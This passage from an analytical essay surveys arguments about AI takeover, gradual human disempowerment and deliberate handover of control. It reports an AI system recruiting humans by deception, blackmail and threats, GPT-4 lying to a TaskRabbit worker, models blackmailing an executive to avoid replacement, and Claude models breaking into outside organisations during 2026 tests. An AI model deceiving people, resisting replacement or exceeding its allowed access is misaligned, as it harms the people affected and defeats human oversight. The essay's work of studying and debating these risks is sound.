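Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies of the AI, based on a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and make more copies of themselves. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet.

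The figure depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, and systems that reason at length before answering need a lot. The copies would also be easier to attack than the same number of people if they all ran in a few dozen data centres, which an army could reach. Karnofsky replies that people would probably spread AI systems throughout the economy themselves, because it would be profitable, and might put them in charge of robots and weapons. The systems could behave well while their numbers grew. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that revolutions have them too, and that people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

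### Why AI gaining power need not mean people losing it

Bales distinguishes power over people from power to achieve things. On this distinction, AI systems could acquire great wealth and technology without people losing any power. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the systems would do to people or take from them.

AI systems might control people to use their labour or to prevent interference. Bales notes that this requires a "Goldilocks zone", in which AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance. AI may pass through this zone as it improves, but perhaps any system that could control people would have little to gain from doing so.

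AI systems might also use up land, energy and materials that people need. They would have no need to give people orders, so this doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require aims of almost unlimited scope. A system that wanted to answer one question about a share price would need few resources. In an intermediate case, people keep most of the Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People could live very well on Earth but would have little say in civilisation's future.

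Force might also be a poor way for an AI system to achieve its goals. Countries often trade with their neighbours instead of invading them, because wars are expensive even for the winner. People under attack would try to shut the system down, with other AI systems to help them. Bales concludes that peaceful trade could sometimes serve an AI system better.

MIRI rejects the idea that trade would protect people for long. It compares people to horses, which humans stopped trading with once they had cars, turning many of the surplus animals into glue. The comparison is fair for a world in which machines do everything people do, only more cheaply, but it has little bearing on the years before that, when human work is still needed. The argument that trade protects people therefore applies to the earlier period and MIRI's argument to the later one, though trade in the earlier period could finance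 the machines that replace human workers.

Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if one accepts the assumptions of writers such as Bostrom and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

### Payment, deception and threats

The refusal view's best evidence is that AI systems cannot yet run a power grid or a chip plant without people. Karnofsky answers that an AI system could recruit them. It could deceive some people, blackmail others, and sincerely promise others that it would treat them well once it was in charge. Its allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. The resulting "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people, which would make it hard for the authorities to find. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*,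 adds that a system might negotiate openly and threaten cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tell a story of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sable, a fictional AI system, escapes from the company that built it, obtains money and finds people to work for it, some of whom do not know what it is. It eventually secretly causes a cancer epidemic. Governments and companies then give AI more and more computing power, because AI is the best hope of finding cures. The story, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer as a prediction, illustrates how people could eagerly help an AI system, for excellent reasons, without consenting to what it was doing.

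People who help because of a lie or a threat have not consented. Payment does not secure consent to a takeover either. A technician who repairs a server for a fee may understand the job and do it gladly, but has agreed only to repair a server. The allies who believe Karnofsky's sincere promise are a harder case, because they might fully understand the plan and support it. Their agreement is still not consent to a takeover, because nobody gave them the right to accept one for everyone else.

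History suggests that people will do a lot of work without knowing what it is for. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women sat at control panels and kept the needles on dials within limits. They were enriching uranium, but most learned this only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Some scientists and officials had to understand the whole project, and an AI system could do that part itself. But the US government had guards, censors and wartime patriotism to discourage questions, and a system acting in secret would have none of these.

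### Experiments on persuasion

An AI system could hire somebody to repair a server with little persuasion, but it would have to be more persuasive if the task seemed risky or strange. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI models change people's opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, which covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people in conversation, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

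Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had started out opposed. When they contacted some participants a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

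These are large effects for a short conversation, but changing someone's opinion of a housing policy is very different from recruiting an accomplice. The participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, describes a test slightly closer to recruitment, in which people were paid for correct answers in a quiz while either another person or an AI model tried to influence them. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, the model lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans lowered it by about 8. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for success, but they were not trained, and the quiz money was a small sum. The result therefore counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at talking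 others into harming themselves, but it does not refute it.

There is less evidence about deception and threats directed at particular people. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, evaluators from the group that later became METR had the model ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to operate the website for the model.

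In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the experiment is better evidence that models can recognise when a threat would work than that they would often make one.

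### The incidents of 2026

An AI system that can break into a computer doesn't need to persuade the computer's owner for access. In July 2026, just over a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not previously noticed the break-ins.

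ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic's models had to find secret information on another machine. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. The models came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Older models continued even after finding evidence that they were on the real internet, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own.

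In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In a different case, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the earlier incidents. Its testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which was their normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations.

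Supporters of the refusal view can point out that every one of Anthropic's cases began with something people did. Somebody left a connection open or opened it on purpose, and the testers ran the models without the public versions' safeguards. Better procedures would have prevented much of this. But the affected organisations had granted the models nothing and had no opportunity to refuse, and some didn't know there was anything to refuse.

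The incidents support the seizure view mainly by showing that AI agents can enter systems without the owners' permission. They are not evidence that any model wants power, since by Anthropic's account its models were trying to complete the exercise. The older models' behaviour is still a little worrying, because they kept going when the evidence suggested that the exercise had become real. This is the kind of persistence MIRI describes, and it required no hidden aim.

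### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic assessed the danger from its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. However, it considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

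The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

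The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In terms of Carlsmith's sum, they were somewhat confident that $p$ was small but knew rather little about the values. A low risk of that kind will not stay low by itself as the models improve.

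The models' capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

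### How long AI will need people, and for what

A system that hides its aims can wait to act. Companies are building robots and automating data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, so the system might come to depend less on people without doing anything itself. People might even hand over control deliberately. The refusal view is strongest if the physical work takes many decades to automate, because people would then have many chances to notice a problem while they could still act on it. If robots can repair power stations and make chips within ten years, a misaligned system would have to keep up its good behaviour for only that long.

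The two sides also disagree about what AI would need from people in the meantime. If it needs only their labour, it may get most of what it wants by paying them and telling a plausible story. Refusal would be a much stronger check if AI needs people who understand what they are working on, because few engineers would knowingly help build a system that nobody could overrule.

At present, the economy requires some people to understand what they are helping with, but not others. A delivery driver rarely knows what is in the box, but a bank has to find out who its customers are, and a safety inspector has to know what a factory makes. Such rules force somebody to understand at least part of a plan before it can go ahead. An AI system that was good at forging documents could get past some of them, and could do so more easily if banks and inspectors had already left the checking to AI.

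## The view that control passes gradually through ordinary choices

The gradual view, unlike the seizure view, doesn't require an AI system that pursues its own aims against people's wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, describes how humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Companies, governments and consumers would each have good reasons to use AI in place of people, and after enough of these choices the institutions that run the world would no longer need people.

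Kulveit and colleagues apply the AI research term "alignment" to whole institutions, calling an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They consider today's institutions fairly well aligned, though not perfectly or always justly, and worry that AI will remove the main reason they are aligned.

### Why institutions have served people

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because institutions have always needed them to function. This need forces even those in charge who don't care about other people's welfare to provide for it. A factory owner who cares only about profit must still offer wages that workers will accept, and a dictator who cares only about power must still keep the army fed and reasonably content.

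This dependence has never guaranteed decent treatment. States that relied entirely on human workers and soldiers have seized property, taken away rights and committed genocide. But depending on people limited how long a regime could neglect their basic needs before it collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate this protection because nobody has lived without it.

If AI can do people's work, they can still vote and choose what to buy, but they have less leverage. A strike costs a company nothing if it no longer employs the strikers, and a boycott by people with little money barely reduces its revenue. La Boétie argued that a tyrant could not survive without his subjects' support, but the gradual view concerns rulers who no longer need that support.

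### Workers and customers

Consumer spending is around 70% of US output, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. A barista makes coffee and spends the wages on rent and shoes, which gives other people a reason to build flats and make shoes. The economy produces what people want mainly because people have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

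Earlier machines replaced people at some tasks, and people moved on to others. An accountant with a calculator still has to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in thinking that AI could be different, because it might do the new jobs too. Most people would then lose their main source of income.

Employers would have several reasons to switch to AI besides pressure from competitors. Training a human expert takes years, while copying a trained AI system takes only computing power. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security when they hire people, and few similar rules apply to software. Expecting the switch can also help cause it. A student who thinks AI will soon write contracts has less reason to study law, and a law firm that thinks so has less reason to train juniors. Ten years later there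 are fewer good young lawyers, and the firm has to use AI whether or not it was the better choice at the start.

Control over spending may also shift to AI. Companies already use algorithms to recommend products, trade shares and plan deliveries, and they could let AI choose their suppliers and investments. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may get richer while a shrinking part of the economy responds to what they want. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Many people might then be unable to afford food and housing, even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

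It isn't obvious who would buy all that land. If people own the AI companies, the money still belongs to people, even if only to a few. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell suggested one answer in 2023, describing a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because it is faster. Such companies could grow for a long time by supplying each other with chips, power and machines. Once they needed neither human workers nor human customers, they would have no commercial reason to protect people. But their shareholders could still demand dividends, so the web would escape human control only if they had also lost the ability to give effective orders.

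### Audiences and ideas

Kulveit and colleagues treat customs, beliefs and works of art as spreading from person to person, a little like species that live in human hosts. Recipes and currencies spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Other ideas spread by force or by exploiting human weaknesses. But ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited how harmful a culture could become.

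AI could remove that limit, because it can write songs and stories, pass them on, and choose which ones to promote. Some people already describe chatbots as close friends, and others have AI romantic partners. Kulveit and colleagues expect such relationships to become more common because human patience and affection are scarce, while AI can offer an endless supply of something similar. Ideas might then succeed because AI systems copy them easily, whether or not they benefit people. An ideology that was bad for nearly everyone could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

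Their early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a different company's model, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. So behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is poor evidence that machine culture could spread without a human audience.

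Human culture could also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples have better tools for making art and can reach more people with it than before, but they live in states where others make most of the important decisions.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. To get a skilled workforce and a motivated army, governments had to build schools and give people some reason to fight. Kulveit and colleagues add that even authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan needed to invest in education, which helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later.

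Governments also have to act through people, who can refuse. A police officer can ignore an order to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can overlook a missing form. With autonomous weapons, a government would need the loyalty of fewer soldiers, and AI surveillance might identify the organisers of a protest before it began. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need other AI systems to explain it to them.

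Governments would have respectable reasons to make these changes. Software can work all night, and it doesn't take bribes or plot against ministers. Kulveit and colleagues think the early results could include less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. A politician who opposed the changes would have to tell voters to accept worse services because of a loss of influence they had not yet noticed.

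### A government that lives on AI profits

Suppose that a government raises all its money from taxes on wages and on AI profits. Let $\lambda$ be the share of its revenue that comes from wages. If a policy changes total wages by a fraction $a$ and AI profits by a fraction $b$, with tax rates unchanged, then revenue $R$ changes by

$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)\,b.$$

Suppose that AI companies ask for electricity that several towns are using. If the government agrees, offices and workshops will have to close early, which will cut wages by 10%, and AI profits will rise by 1%. If 80% of government revenue comes from wages and the rest from AI profits, the government would lose 7.8% of its income, so even a minister who cared only about money would refuse. Years later, after companies have replaced most of their staff, wages provide only 5% of revenue. The same deal would now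 raise the government's income by 0.45%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a government could start to neglect its citizens even if its ministers became no greedier.

The people who have lost their jobs still need an income, and the obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this would help people economically but weaken them politically. Citizens would depend on the state for income instead of funding it, so the government could pressure them by threatening their payments, and they could no longer pressure it by refusing to work or pay tax. The government would also no longer recover what it spends on schools and hospitals through taxes on a healthy, skilled workforce. It might still hold elections, but it would lose less by ignoring them.

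Some countries already depend largely on income that their citizens did not earn, such as oil revenue. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described such countries in the Arab world as "rentier states". Their governments can tax lightly, and Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens then take less part in politics, while the government uses its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Norway is an awkward case for this theory because it earns a great deal from oil and is a stable democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes wages heavily and needs human workers and soldiers. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive large unearned revenues, though it doesn't show whether they would survive if the government hardly needed its citizens. It also suggests that countries would do better to settle how they will share AI profits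 while workers can still bargain.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another for bad ends as easily as for good ones, so the state may not restrain the economy, and public opinion may not restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that had replaced its workers with AI could use the savings to lobby for rules that make further replacement easier.

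Attempts to fix the problem can also move it somewhere else. Payments to people who lose their jobs make them more dependent on the government. If officials restrict manipulative AI content, they gain more power over what citizens read and say. If a country gives voters more direct control to prevent this, whoever can manipulate opinion gains more control over the state. All institutions face the temptation to use AI at the same time, so none is likely to stay unaffected and able to rescue the others.

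The tobacco example can also support the opposite conclusion. Doctors, campaigners and governments eventually reduced smoking substantially in many countries, despite the industry's money. Kulveit and colleagues have good reasons to think that a loss of influence in one area could spread to others, but they describe these connections as neutral, so a recovery could spread too. However, the campaigners against smoking had jobs, savings and votes that politicians needed.

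### Wages and work

The economic step of the argument is the easiest to check against data. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income.

The 60% in *Gradual Disempowerment* also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the ten-point difference from this figure does not mean that workers' share suddenly fell. The share going to employees peaked around 1970 and has mostly drifted down since, so most of the decline came long before modern AI.

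A falling share doesn't require anyone to lose a job, either. If $w$ is average hourly pay, $H$ the number of hours worked and $Y$ total income, labour's share is

$$\frac{wH}{Y} = \frac{w}{Y/H},$$

so it falls whenever pay per hour grows more slowly than output per hour. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, because companies would need fewer hours of work to produce the same amount. In the United States it has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, so mass replacement should show up as several years of growth well above that rate. A fall in labour's share without such a speed-up would look more like pay lagging behind profits.

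One year of data can't settle the question. Statisticians revise these figures, profits rise and fall with the business cycle, and a boom in building data centres can enrich some companies without replacing any workers. Rising wages wouldn't refute the theory, because Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Better evidence for the theory would be a decade in which labour's share of income fell, output per hour grew faster and people worked far fewer hours.

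Even that would not show whether people had lost control, since the money might be going to human shareholders who knew what they were doing with it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions those systems make.

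### Earlier versions of the argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a sudden takeover was unlikely. He thought machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, which is often different from what they want. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety, so an AI system used to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. Christiano feared that society would slowly lose control of its direction as it got better at pursuing such targets. He also warned that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, which is closer to the seizure view.

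The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" AI catastrophes in 2024. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and economic disruption. Together they weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kulveit and colleagues also describe slow damage, but their scenario doesn't require a shock, because people could lose their influence while everything seemed to be running smoothly.

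In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance, separate from other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI and go extinct as a result. Critch expected the decisive period to be the 2030s, as companies automated enough industries to keep an economy going without people.

### Owners, voters and loyal AI

An obvious objection is that AI companies have human owners. Shareholders can replace a company's directors, and the directors can replace its AI systems. If AI did all the work, its owners would get the profits. Humans would be extremely unequal, but some of them would still be in charge.

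Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when an economy is growing very fast. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the land and excellent political connections, but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. This shows that a ruling class can decline without anyone confiscating its property. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their decline is weaker evidence that owners would lose power to AI. For that to happen, owners would also have to stop understanding what their companies were doing. Kulveit and colleagues think this might happen, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely.

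Voters could also respond by electing politicians who tax AI, keep humans in important posts and guarantee everyone an income. Democracies already spend a great deal on people who neither work nor fight, such as pensioners, so usefulness can't be the only reason governments consider people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker if a sense of fairness keeps much of its influence without economic pressure. But pensioners used to work, have relatives who still do, and live in countries whose governments need the cooperation of millions of other people. Nobody knows how generous a state would be if it needed almost none of its citizens.

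A more hopeful objection is that AI could represent people. Everyone might have a loyal AI adviser that read new laws, negotiated with companies and warned its user about policies that would leave ordinary people powerless. Such advisers could also help millions of people to organise, and the difficulty of organising is one of the main obstacles to resisting slow change. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates of this kind as one remedy.

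Proponents of this view do not think making individual AI systems loyal would be enough. A tax office's system would be loyal to the tax office and a bank's to the bank, and each could do its job perfectly while citizens as a whole lost influence. A personal adviser could tell its user that this was happening, but it would still have to negotiate for someone whose work nobody needed, often against the better-funded advisers of large companies. Loyal AI would therefore help most while people still had something to bargain with, especially if they used it to secure legal rights that would be hard to take away later.

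Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own, and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed their paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* but knew of no good solution. He thought the problem would remain even if humanity survived the more dramatic dangers.

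### Resistance and missing steps

People in these scenarios put up very little resistance, and Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this makes the scenarios implausible. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe many ways in which each change makes the next one worse, but none in which people notice the trend and push back.

Workers have often resisted automation. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. They might form a political movement against people whose incomes depend on AI, and the conflict could turn violent.

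Countries may also respond to AI differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States has preferred to regulate AI lightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that the whole world would drift towards the same permanent loss of control.

The title of Jedlička's paper refers to a social upheaval that begins because people expect very advanced AI, before anyone has built it. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. A prediction that people will lose control to AI could instead help prevent that loss, if enough people believed it and acted in time.

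Jedlička gives a convincing reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment. Society might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and a revolt that failed could strengthen the existing order. The Luddites resisted, but the government sent soldiers against them and the machines stayed. Resistance tends to work best when the people resisting are doing something that others need, so the outcome depends largely on whether people react while they still have that advantage.

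Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that writers on AI catastrophe rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems would lead to disaster. Chin treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks, so evidence about one may reveal little about the other.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to supply some of the missing steps. Governments already pay more attention to visible crises than to slow, hidden dangers. Sahoo suggests that AI systems designed to capture attention would make this worse. Each emergency would take money and experts away from long-term planning. Officials would then delegate more of the planning to AI, until nobody on the staff could dispute its recommendations. Politicians would still vote on budgets, but they couldn't evaluate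 the decisions they were approving.

In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some standard safeguards. These dates are not a forecast, because they come from equations that Sahoo chose without using data from real governments. The simulation illustrates how lost expertise could lead to more delegation, and then to further loss of expertise. Researchers could test this by following several government departments as they adopt AI and checking how often their staff can still find errors in its advice.

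### How 272 experts rated the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

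One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. People might feel disempowered as a result, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become worse at thinking for themselves. Experts rated a risk's severity only if they knew the subject, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

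The experts considered dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information the five most severe risks. Loss of agency was not among them, nor was it in the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. But the experts put the chance that loss of agency would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at between 5% and 10%, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a less tangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

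Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The true five-year risk may well be lower. But five years is short for a process that could take decades, and experts may find it easier to imagine a disastrous cyberattack than a disastrous series of small changes.

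Loss of agency also covers only part of the gradual view. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear belongs under concentration of power, or under inequality and unemployment. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from each of those at about 11% even with precautions, so their middling rating for loss of agency doesn't mean they dismissed the wider argument.

One expert said they expected the risk to be badly neglected over the next five years, although the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might come during that time. They imagined millions of AI agents interacting in ways nobody had planned, in a system that society depended on too heavily to switch off. Another expert estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 5% with precautions. This expert mentioned gradual disempowerment when explaining the estimate and held users primarily responsible.

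For most of the 24 risks, the panel disagreed with that last judgement. It assigned main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, although it considered users and the wider public the most exposed. One expert wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

### Help without agreement

On the gradual view, as on the refusal view, AI would gain its power through human cooperation. The gradual view involves far more cooperation than any story about an escaped system. A manager buys software, a voter asks for shorter queues, a student chooses a different degree, and a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening. Each of them helps to make people less necessary by doing something that a reasonable friend would not tell them to stop.

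This makes refusal harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Limiting an AI system's access is a good defence against one that might misuse it, but in this scenario the systems stay within their permissions and do useful work. Nobody asks the public to accept the final result, and many of the people who bring it about would probably vote against it if asked. Whether they consent to it by accepting each step is a separate question. In the country with the tax office, refusing was easiest at the beginning, but no minister had a good reason to refuse then because the system sorted returns better than the staff did.

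## The view that control should be handed over deliberately

In the country with the tax office, ministers lost control without deciding to give it up. Some people think a government should one day hand over control deliberately, because a well-designed AI system might run a country better and more safely than people can. The essayist Scott Alexander defended a version of this idea in "Against Against Handover" in October 2026. Critics attacked the idea as "handoverism", and by the end of November executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had publicly rejected it.

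The word covers people who want a handover and people who merely expect one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) begins with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die.

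### People who want AI to replace humanity

Handoverism differs from successionism, the belief that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. In *AI*, the investor Parekh (2026) reports that Alexander finds handoverism plausible because aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve human interests best. Alexander thinks almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

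A few people support handing over control deliberately. Ginevra Lily Davis argues in her essay "The Silicon Man" that creating humanity's successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. She calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Elon Musk has used the same word. Teslo doesn't think the position is common, though she has overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed. The case for handover fails if AI would treat people badly, although a committed successionist might not object to that treatment.

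### Tasks, strategy and power

A health ministry could let an AI system schedule operations, and return to its old method within weeks if waiting times rose. It could also let the system make strategic decisions, such as which diseases to spend money on. Ministers could still overrule those decisions if they understood enough to know when they should. Or the ministry could give the system permanent control of the budget, the hospitals and the procedure for replacing the system itself. The first two arrangements are delegation, and only the third is a handover, because nobody has an assured way to take the power back.

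People can lose their say over strategy while keeping their formal authority. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, an Oversight Committee has authority over a group of obedient superintelligent systems. The systems negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterparts, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong, and it eventually agreed.

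People can also keep making the decisions but lose the power to stop the system. Suppose a company's managers choose every product and feature, but AI agents write all the code and nobody at the company could find a flaw that an agent deliberately hid. The managers then have to trust the agents not to hide one. If people are worried about losing the power to stop the system, telling them that "humans still make all the important decisions" doesn't address their concern.

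It is hard to say, though, when delegating work to AI becomes handing over control. People don't say that shareholders have handed over their company, even though its employees could wreck it if they all acted together. But employees have different interests, and a firm can replace them one at a time, whereas thousands of copies of one AI model might all pursue the same goal. So it matters how many independent checks remain, as well as how much work AI does.

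### Reasons to hand over control

The simplest argument for handing over control is that AI might exercise it better than people do. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) attributes this argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. By her account, they think that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this with driving, arguing that if statistics show autonomous cars are safer, people should drive much less, or not at all.

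The comparison works well for jobs with an agreed measure of success. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, so a safety record can settle who should drive. A government also has to decide what to aim for, such as how to divide spending between the old and the young. An AI system might know exactly what effects each choice would have and still have no better claim than anyone else to decide.

Another argument concerns weapons. As technology improves, people can do more damage and may find it harder to recover. If $r$ is the probability in any year that people cause a catastrophe with such weapons, and it stays constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe in $n$ years is

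$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If $r$ is 0.2% a year, an invented figure, the risk over 300 years is about 45%. Someone who accepts this calculation might prefer an AI ruler that never loses its temper or misreads a radar screen.

But the yearly risk need not stay constant. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has since dismantled most of them without help from AI. Any small yearly chance that the AI's aims drift or that it makes a terrible mistake would also add up, and people might have no way to correct it.

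AI could also help rivals keep their promises. The United States and China might both want a permanent agreement to respect each other's sovereignty, but neither can bind its future leaders. If both could inspect an AI system and confirm that it would enforce the agreement faithfully, they might avoid a dangerous arms race. This would be much more limited than a general handover because the system would only enforce one treaty, but it would still need enough power to stop either country from breaking it.

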